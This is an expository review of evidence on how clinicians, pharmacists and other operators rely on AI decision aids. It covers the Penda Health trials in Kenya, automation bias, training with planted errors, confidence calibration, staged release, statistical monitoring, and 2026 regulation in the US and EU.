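Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its aid, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

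*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians, chosen in effect at random, had the aid. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved the aid rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the aid made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

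OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped write it. The raters saw only the notes, and the aid prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care.

In the first month, clinicians often ignored red alerts that Penda's reviewers considered sound. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the aid's last response on at least one part of the visit was red. For comparison, it also ran the aid silently for the clinicians who didn't have it. At first the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. It fell substantially after Penda coached them, asked respected colleagues to promote the aid and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'.

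The "left in red" rate has the same flaw as any acceptance rate. It falls when a clinician corrects a mistake, but also when a clinician gives in to a wrong alert or rewords the notes until the alert clears. A clinic that rewards a low rate should also check how often the alerts are right.

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the aid, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

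The main problem at Penda was that clinicians relied too little on good advice. The panel may have misjudged some who didn't record their reasons in the notes, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large share.

The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the aid (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 patients whose clinician did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid, but the true effect could plausibly be between 45% lower and 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because individual clinics contributed different numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the aid and 401 to the other.

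The aid may still have an effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevents about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the aid as better. But about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so better decisions could lower the failure rate only slightly. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Unlike the earlier study, the trial also gave clinicians no incentives to follow the aid.

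### Cases of no benefit or harm

In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors gained almost nothing from an AI aid that scored much higher on its own than they did. The doctors worked through written diagnostic cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But written cases leave out much of what doctors learn from a real patient, so the model's lead may be smaller in a clinic.

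Aids that look for abnormalities in images have a better, though mixed, record. A trial with 685 patients tested software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a trial closer to everyday practice, which Margondai and colleagues cite, found no gain from the same kind of aid.

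An aid can also make its users' decisions worse when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was incorrect, and another in which wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in AI. These are cases of automation bias, which lowers the score of the person and aid together because the person rejects fewer of the aid's wrong answers.

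Evidence that aids weaken people's own skill is less secure. After several clinics began using AI routinely in colonoscopy, doctors' detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Margondai and colleagues note that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that detection of advanced growths did not clearly fall. The drop could have causes other than lost skill, but it is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance.

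### Whether people should review a stronger aid

If an aid is more accurate than its operators and most of their overrides are wrong, letting them overrule it lowers accuracy. The 2024 review suggests that this is common. On that evidence, an institution that cares only about the number of correct answers should let the aid decide wherever it is clearly more accurate.

The usual reply is that errors differ in how much harm they do. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth keeping in areas such as radiology and bail, even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent rare errors with very high costs. Leaving aside the time that review takes, it does more good than harm if:

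wrong advice rejected × average harm prevented > right advice rejected × average harm caused

The operator in the earlier table who is poor at spotting errors rejects one piece of wrong advice and seven pieces of right advice, which lowers the score from 90 to 84. The review is still worthwhile if the one error it stops would have done more than seven times as much harm as the average error it introduces. That could be true of a pharmacist who blocks one fatal overdose and needlessly replaces seven suitable drugs with slightly less effective ones.

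But the reply depends on people being good at catching serious errors, and the mammography experiment gives reason to doubt that, since readers did worst when the AI was wrong. Overriding the aid can also be dangerous. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home if the aid had not flagged a problem. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If the clinician had overruled that alert, human review would have caused the rare, serious error.

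An institution can test the argument on its own cases. Before a trial, it can decide how serious each type of error is, and during the trial it can record every override and what the aid had advised. If staff mostly stop serious errors and introduce minor ones, human review is worth keeping. If they do the opposite, the institution can limit overrides to cases where people have information the aid lacks, such as an allergy that a patient mentions but the record omits. Where the law or professional ethics require a person to decide, the institution can't remove the reviewer, so it is fairer to compare the person using the aid with the person working alone. By that standard, most aids in both reviews were an improvement.

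## What helps users match their trust to the aid's record?

Operators judge an aid's advice better when they have practised catching its mistakes and when its stated confidence is accurate. Making their own decision before they see the advice probably helps too. Explanations have had mixed results. Institutions should test these measures as carefully as they test the aid. The aim should be trust that matches the aid's record, so a measure that raises trust does harm if staff already trust the aid too much.

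A good test measures both how often operators accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an aid that was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its right advice, so their final answers were right only about 64% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the aid. Varying the explanations and the level of detail in the advice changed how often people followed the aid, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

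### Practice with planted errors

Trainers can plant errors in practice cases and quickly tell operators which ones they missed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and these students got feedback on their fault detection after each 20-minute unit.

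In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it as well. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training.

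The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more carefully but not to watch for missed alarms. Training should therefore include every type of error that matters. For a sepsis aid, these are patients it fails to flag and patients it flags wrongly.

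Practising only with correct advice may be harmful. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to make the AI seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

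The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results are compatible with this, because training reduced one type of error without eliminating it and had no effect on the other.

Planted errors also distort the record that operators see. If an aid is wrong in 1% of real cases but in 20% of practice cases, operators may conclude that it is usually worth overruling. Trainers should therefore point out which errors they planted and give the real error rate.

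### The record on similar cases

Operators can also learn from results their institution has already collected. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's trust responded to both an aid's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a study in which how often an aid agreed with people strongly influenced them when they had little information about its accuracy. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy if the person and the aid make the same mistakes.

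When an aid's accuracy varies between types of case, as it did between age groups at the Boston hospitals, the display can show a separate figure for each type. Narrower groups make the figure more relevant but less certain. If an aid was right in 9 of 12 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be between 43% and 95%. The display should therefore show the number of cases as well as the percentage.

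Henrique and Santos propose software that learns from past decisions whether to trust the person or the aid in a given situation. Using data from earlier studies, they calculate that following the software would have improved the score for good decisions by 10% to 38%. But nobody used it while making those decisions, so people might ignore it in practice. The software would also need testing, because it is itself a decision aid.

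### Stated confidence

Some aids attach a confidence figure to each answer. These figures are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Testers can check this by grouping past answers by stated confidence and counting what share of each group was right.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when an aid's stated confidence is wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people tried to identify the city in a photograph from three choices, saw an aid's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The aid was 70% accurate for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between three groups.

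| Average stated confidence | People who noticed it was wrong | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | – | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |

When the confidence figure was off by ten percentage points, people lost about 40% of the benefit they could have gained from the aid, and most of them did not notice the error.

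In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told new participants whether the aid was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. But participants also trusted the aid's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before, and those with the overconfident aid rejected more of its good advice. Participants' results did not improve significantly. Correcting a misleading confidence figure before release is therefore better than warning operators about it.

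Even accurate confidence figures may not improve decisions. Henrique and Santos cite a study in which such figures improved trust calibration but not performance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence weakly predicted whether they switched answers.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Users who make their own judgement first have something to compare the aid's advice with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which 240 trainee teachers judged classroom scenarios. One group made a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and the group that judged first was less susceptible to them. That group also had an extra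 review stage, so the benefit may not have come from the order alone.

Recording the first decision also shows what the advice changed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, one group of clinicians consulted the AI only as a second opinion. Their scores for choosing what to do next rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They took about a minute longer per case than clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, but this difference could have been due to chance. Without six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was a minute and a half and statistically significant.

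The main risk of having people decide before they see the AI's answer is that they will stick to a wrong first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, even after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right. This was an exploratory analysis of only 27 people, but it suggests that deciding first is most useful where staff accept too much wrong advice. At the Penda clinics in Kenya, where clinicians ignored too much good advice, it could worsen the problem.

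### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help operators check an aid's reasoning, but researchers often don't test whether it does. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI understandable to people. Only 253 used terms that suggested human testing, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported a study with people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the research took place, gives 126 on its website.

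The true share is probably higher. The search terms, applied to titles and abstracts, included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included user tests of their methods. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%.

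Many of the tests in the 128 papers were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many tests only asked people whether they found the method explainable, but someone could answer yes and still follow the aid when it is wrong.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 written cases with scans, and randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

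Some of that advantage may have come from better answers. GPT-4 produced its output separately for each format, and it was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so its benefit remains uncertain.

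The third format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation. Doctors are used to lists like this, which may have made the wrong answer look more credible. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a separate study, found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

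Explanations seem more useful when people can check them against the case. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which giving people reasons the advice might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people thought more critically when questions asked them to reflect on the advice, but they still tended to follow the aid when it was wrong.

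### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, is a checklist based on the standards that American intelligence agencies use for their reports. It rates an aid from 1 to 4 on nine criteria: sourcing, uncertainty, the separation of evidence from assumptions, alternatives, relevance, logic, consistency, accuracy and visual presentation. The total ranges from 9 to 36.

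*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who rated an aid higher on the checklist also trusted it more and did better work. The researchers analysed results from 146 airport security officers, who used an aid to compare photographs of faces, and 23 intelligence analysts, who used one to search documents for a terrorist threat. Each aid had two versions, and the one designed to rate highly gave more information, such as the aid's confidence and the source of its data. Participants used one version, then rated it on the checklist and answered two trust questionnaires.

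| Average result | Officers, high-rated version | Officers, low-rated version | Analysts, high-rated version | Analysts, low-rated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST rating | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | report score 2.82 | report score 3.33 |

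Overall trust was higher with the high-rated versions, but the difference was statistically significant only on the officers' first questionnaire. Performance did not differ significantly in either group. The officers took two seconds longer per decision with the high-rated version.

People who rated an aid higher on MAST also tended to report more trust in it. But they gave both ratings at the end of the session, so a good general impression of the aid could have raised both.

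The face-matching aid was right about 60% of the time on difficult pairs and more than 95% of the time on easy ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy was roughly 78%, so officers with either version did no better than the aid alone. The extra information did not noticeably help them catch the aid's mistakes. Salehi and colleagues did not test whether trust matched the aid's reliability, and in the published version, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, they describe the connection between MAST and appropriate trust as "an open question". A high MAST score is therefore some evidence that people will trust an aid, but it is not evidence that their trust is warranted.

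### Reporting failures and their causes

The evidence that failure reports help is mostly indirect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which operators were more likely to stop monitoring a highly reliable system, particularly if nobody explained its behaviour. The F-16 pilots kept trusting their collision-avoidance system despite a known fault because they could predict when the fault would occur.

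A useful failure report would identify the affected cases, the cause and whether developers have fixed it. For instance, surgeons who knew that the Toronto kidney model had failed because of the image format could limit their distrust to images in that format.

### A four-step release plan

An institution can also give an aid a larger role as evidence accumulates. There is little research on how best to do this. Bogner, Thomas and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2022 and found only nine studies that explicitly reported what had helped or hindered AI decision aids in clinical use (*Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2026).

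The following hypothetical plan is for an aid that recommends 20 drug doses a day. Reviewers check every recommendation against a safe range, and the hospital wants fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong doses to reach patients. From step 2, the hospital also adds two invented prescriptions with wrong advice to the pharmacists' queue each day and blocks them from being dispensed.

| Step | How pharmacists use the aid | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
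|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They don't see its advice | At most 1 wrong recommendation in 473 | After a second error, developers fix the aid and the count restarts |
| 2 | They choose a dose, then see the advice | They catch at least 45 of 46 planted errors and reject no more than 5% of right advice | The aid makes 2 errors in a block of 100 real doses |
| 3 | They see the advice first and check every dose | At most 1 wrong recommendation in 4,742 since step 1 began, and at least 45 of the last 46 planted errors caught | They miss 3 planted errors in a block of 20, or the aid makes 2 errors in a block of 100 real doses |
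| 4 | They approve routine doses as a list and fully check one in five at random | – | A full check finds 1 wrong recommendation |

Passing step 1 gives 95% confidence that the aid is wrong less than 1% of the time. Catching 45 of 46 planted errors gives the same confidence that pharmacists miss fewer than one error in ten. If both are true, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the doses the aid recommends will be wrong and get past the pharmacist, as long as real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. The limit on rejecting correct advice is necessary because a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

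Pharmacists leave most doses unchecked in step 4, so the aid itself has to be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing this takes 4,742 doses, or about eight months from the start of step 1. Even then, an average of four wrong doses will get through for each one that a full check catches. The hospital should therefore use step 4 only for drugs where a wrong dose does little harm.

The conditions for returning to a lower level of reliance should detect a serious decline in the aid's accuracy without too many false alarms. One such condition could be two or more errors in a block of 100 cases. An aid that is wrong in 0.1% of cases has a 0.5% chance of meeting it, while one that is wrong in 5% of cases has a 96% chance.

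### Measures that only persuade

Some of these measures could raise trust in a bad aid as easily as in a good one. Bogner and colleagues list peer endorsement among the factors that helped hospitals introduce AI aids. But a colleague's praise, like the F-16 pilots' video of a save, doesn't show how often the aid fails.

People who follow a good aid more often will usually get better results, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Better results alone therefore don't show that a measure helped users match their trust to the aid's record. Suppose people answering questions with two options accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. After a persuasive presentation about the aid, both rates rise by 15 points, to 85% and 65%.

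| Type of case | Right answers before the presentation | Right answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases, where the aid is right 90% of the time | 68% | 80% |
| Hard cases, where the aid is right 40% of the time | 58% | 55% |

A test that used only ordinary cases would make the presentation look successful even if it only persuaded operators to trust the aid more. Testers can check for this with a simulation that randomly assigns each operator a reliable or an unreliable version of the aid, and randomly assigns whether they see the presentation. If the presentation improves calibration, it should widen the gap in trust and reliance between the two versions. If trust rises equally for both, the presentation is raising trust without improving calibration.

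Even operators who are good at rejecting wrong advice may not make up for a weaker aid. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms first read by either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. But the AI's first readings were less accurate than the radiologists' (80.8% against 85.0%), and the final decisions were also less accurate when the AI went first.

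## How long does the evidence hold once the aid or its setting changes?

Test results remain good evidence of an aid's reliability for as long as the aid, its cases, its users and any opponents stay much as they were during the test, which could be years or a few days. Institutions therefore have to keep measuring an aid after release and decide in advance which results would make them withdraw it. The rules in force in late 2026 require this for some aids and exempt others, and they often let makers run their own tests on routine updates.

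### Four ways a record expires

The cases can change while the software stays the same. During CHARTwatch's silent trial in Toronto, the hospital adopted a new blood test and later rearranged its wards because of the pandemic, and the team had to adjust the software both times. A change in patients' ages can also affect how often a model raises alerts. At the error rates that Tuttle and colleagues measured in Boston, the second Epic sepsis model flags about 10 of every 1,000 patients under 34 and 346 of every 1,000 over 69. If a hospital that treated only these two groups went from equal numbers of each to four older patients for every younger one, its alerts would rise from 178 to 279 per 1,000 stays without any change to the model.

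When an aid is updated, its record of reliability has to start again. The new version may be better, as when the second Epic model beat the first at all four health systems that tested both. But updates can arrive faster than anyone can test them. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders, and Kreps writes that developers updated it within days while units were using it in combat. An aid built on another company's language model can change even if its maker does nothing. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the supplier may update the model after release.

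A system's reliability depends on its settings as well as its software. According to Kreps, NATO officials acknowledge that member states apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, so one country's record with a system may not hold for another country that uses it.

Users also change. At the Penda clinics in Kenya, clinicians ignored fewer red alerts after coaching, so the same aid had a different effect on care. Operators may also check an aid's output less as it builds up a good record, or trained staff may leave. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, recommends that military units using decision aids renew their certification regularly. This makes sense because testing only the software would miss a decline in how well people use it.

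Opponents adapt on purpose, so an aid's past average error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against them. Armies rarely publish how an enemy fooled a decision aid, so the most familiar example is email, where spammers reword their messages until a filter lets them through. Suppose a targeting aid misses 1% of vehicles overall but nearly all of those under a certain kind of netting. Once the enemy notices, it will put that netting on as many vehicles as it can, and the aid's miss rate could rise far above 1%. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled military systems, requires some tests to include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data. These tests help, but they cover only the tricks that testers think of.

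### When a warning changes the outcome

Forecasters can score a hurricane forecast by seeing where the storm went, because the forecast doesn't affect the storm's path. A hospital warning is supposed to change what happens to the patient, so if it works, the patient recovers and the warning later looks like a false alarm.

Suppose an aid flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and misses another 20 who will deteriorate. The table shows how its scores change if staff act on the alerts and prevent deterioration in 10 of the 30.

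| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff save 10 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Warnings that appear right | 30% | 20% |
| Deteriorating patients the aid appears to catch | 60% | 50% |

The aid is equally good in both columns. If staff had saved all 30 patients, every warning would have looked false, and a hospital judging the aid by these figures would have withdrawn it when it was helping patients most.

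Alerts can also make an aid look better than it is. In the 2026 test of the second Epic model, only patients who had received cultures and antibiotics could count as sepsis cases. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, a patient who otherwise would not have counted could become a case, and the alert would appear correct.

Retraining a model on such records can do harm. If flagged patients usually recovered because staff treated them, the new model may learn that patients with those signs are safe and stop flagging them. Alerts can also change the model's inputs. CONCERN treats extra measurements as a sign that a nurse is worried, so if a hospital required extra measurements after every alert, the alert itself could raise the patient's next score.

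The cleanest solution is to withhold a small random share of alerts and see what happens to those patients, but this takes a long time. CHARTwatch sends about 950 alerts a year, so withholding 5% would give only about 47 patients a year to study. If 30% of them deteriorated, the true rate could plausibly be 13 percentage points higher or lower. Staff may also refuse to hide warnings that they believe save lives. In that case, the hospital can log what staff did after each alert and have reviewers who don't know whether there was an alert judge if the patient was in danger at the time. It can also compare the results with those of wards where the aid runs silently.

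### Monitoring an aid in use

Monitoring starts with a log of the aid's recommendations. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted military recommendation include the time, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. A monitoring team also needs the input data, the operator's decision, and the outcome with the date it became known. The version number is essential because averaging results across two versions can hide a serious fault in the newer one.

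Some faults can be detected before any outcomes are known. In its first silent trial, the Toronto kidney model flagged every kidney. Even a model that normally flags half of all kidneys would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of flagging 20 in a row. A program that tracks the share of cases flagged, the share of missing inputs and the range of each measurement could have stopped the Toronto model within days. These checks can't show that an aid is right, but they are easy to run and don't require knowing the correct answers.

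When outcomes take time to appear, the team should set a waiting period and score only the cases that have completed it. If the outcome is death within 30 days, patients admitted in September can be scored at the end of October. Scoring them earlier would count some patients who are about to die as survivors, making the latest month look better than it was. Where the wait is very long, as with breast cancers that appear up to two years after screening, experts can review a random sample of cases in the meantime.

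The team then needs a rule for deciding when errors have become too common. A control chart counts errors in equal blocks of cases and raises an alarm above a limit:

limit = n × p + 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of cases in a block and p is the error rate the team expects. For a prescribing aid that is normally wrong in 1% of doses, the limit for a block of 100 doses is 3.98 errors, so four errors raise the alarm.

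A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, updates after every case rather than at the end of a block. In this example, the score starts at zero, rises by 39 for each wrong dose and falls by 1 for each right one, but never drops below zero. The alarm sounds at 100. Suppose doses 10, 25, 45 and 55 are wrong. The score rises to 39 at dose 10. The 14 right doses that follow lower it to 25, and the error at dose 25 raises it to 64. It then falls to 45 before rising to 84 at dose 45, and falls to 75 before reaching 114 at dose 55, which sets off the alarm.

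The 39 comes from comparing the possibility that the aid's error rate is still 1% with the possibility that it has risen to 5%. An error is five times as likely at the 5% rate, while a right answer is only about 4% less likely, so it takes about 39 right answers to offset the evidence from one error (ln 5 / ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 39).

The next table shows how long each method takes on average to raise an alarm at 20 doses a day, assuming errors are independent and both counts start from zero.

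| True error rate | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal, so the alarm is false) | 5,400 doses, 9 months | 3,900 doses, 6.5 months |
| 2% | 710 doses, 5 weeks | 560 doses, 4 weeks |
| 5% | 135 doses, 7 days | 90 doses, 4.5 days |
| 10% | 101 doses, 5 days | 35 doses, under 2 days |

The cumulative sum detects failures faster than the chart but raises more false alarms. The difference in speed is greatest when the aid fails badly, because the chart can't signal a failure until its block ends.

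The cumulative sum can lose this speed if checking is slow. At an error rate of 5%, the aid gives four or five wrong doses before the cumulative sum raises an alarm. If pharmacists need a week to confirm which doses were wrong, the aid gives 11 or 12. If they fully check only one dose in five, collecting 90 checked doses takes more than three weeks, and the aid gives about 22 wrong doses in that time.

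Since this rule produces about two false alarms a year, an alarm should start an investigation rather than automatically end the aid's use. The team can look for a shared cause among the recent errors and have experts review a fresh sample of cases. Some events justify withdrawing the aid at once, such as a broken data feed or a potentially fatal error that the operator didn't catch. The Department of Defense asks its testers to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. An earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but it will probably fail too if the cases have changed. The institution should then put the aid back into silent mode while it finds a fix.

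### What the rules require in late 2026

The table compares four sets of rules. The EU duties don't apply yet.

| | Before release | After release | Who judges the evidence | Whether an update needs new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device with a pre-agreed change plan | The regulator reviews the device and the planned changes | The maker follows the plan and documents each change | The regulator at first, then the maker | Yes, but a planned change that passes needs no new review |
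| US decision support exempt from device rules | No review by the device regulator | No monitoring duties under device law | The hospital or clinician | Not under device law |
| EU high-risk AI system | The maker shows that the system meets the AI Act's requirements | The maker monitors it | The maker for most stand-alone systems, an outside body for high-risk medical devices | A substantial change needs a new assessment unless the first one covered it |
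| US military AI covered by the 2024 manual | Military testers use data hidden from the developers | The programme monitors for changes and drift | The military's own test organisations | When a change meets criteria the programme has set |

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how a medical device maker can get approval for future updates. The maker submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the risks. If the FDA accepts a plan to retrain a model every year, a new version that passes the agreed tests can go straight to hospitals. A version that fails them, or that adds a significant change the plan left out, will probably need a new submission. The current edition, published in 2025, keeps the same three parts.

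These plans usefully require the maker to commit to a pass mark before seeing the results, but the maker then marks its own test. The guidance also recommends telling users how an update changed the device's performance, which would help operators realise that their experience of the old version may no longer apply.

Many decision aids never go through this process. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a law that exempts some software from device rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional, and must let that professional review the basis for its advice so that they don't rely primarily on the advice. Exempt software doesn't have to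 meet device rules before or after release, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The exemption makes the clinician the main safeguard, which is a weak basis for skipping tests given how often the radiologists in earlier experiments followed wrong advice. The FDA does exclude software for time-critical decisions from the exemption because users may not have time to review its reasoning, but Covington notes that the guidance doesn't define "time-critical" or address AI.

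The FDA has not settled how to treat devices built on generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its discussion paper, invited comments until 19 October 2026 and sets no policy. One idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could work for a device whose errors show up quickly, but monitoring could be a poor substitute for a trial if the device's warnings change the outcomes. Under another proposal, a language model's supplier could file information about the model with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

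The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. A law that took effect in July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, medical devices still have to meet the EU's device rules. The Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use.

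The delay also affects which systems the Act will ever cover. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) explains that systems on the market before the deadlines can stay outside the Act unless their makers change them significantly, although those meant for public authorities come under it in 2030. Critics worry that companies will rush risky products to market. The rule could discourage makers from improving an old aid, since a major update would bring it under the Act.

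The American defence manual is stricter about independent testing than either the FDA's change plans or most of the EU's rules for stand-alone systems. Its final test data must share no cases with the developers' data, and the developers never see it. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI until test methods for it mature, but the Pentagon has adopted the technology without waiting for those methods. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through the Maven system, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also calls for adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive testing rules that are not set by law.

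Testing 20 cases a day for 30 days provides 600 cases. If the model never fails, that is enough to rule out a failure rate above 0.5% on one task. Automated tests could cover far more cases, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon was seeking software to run them on newly released models. But the added speed helps only with tasks that have known answers, which excludes much of military planning.

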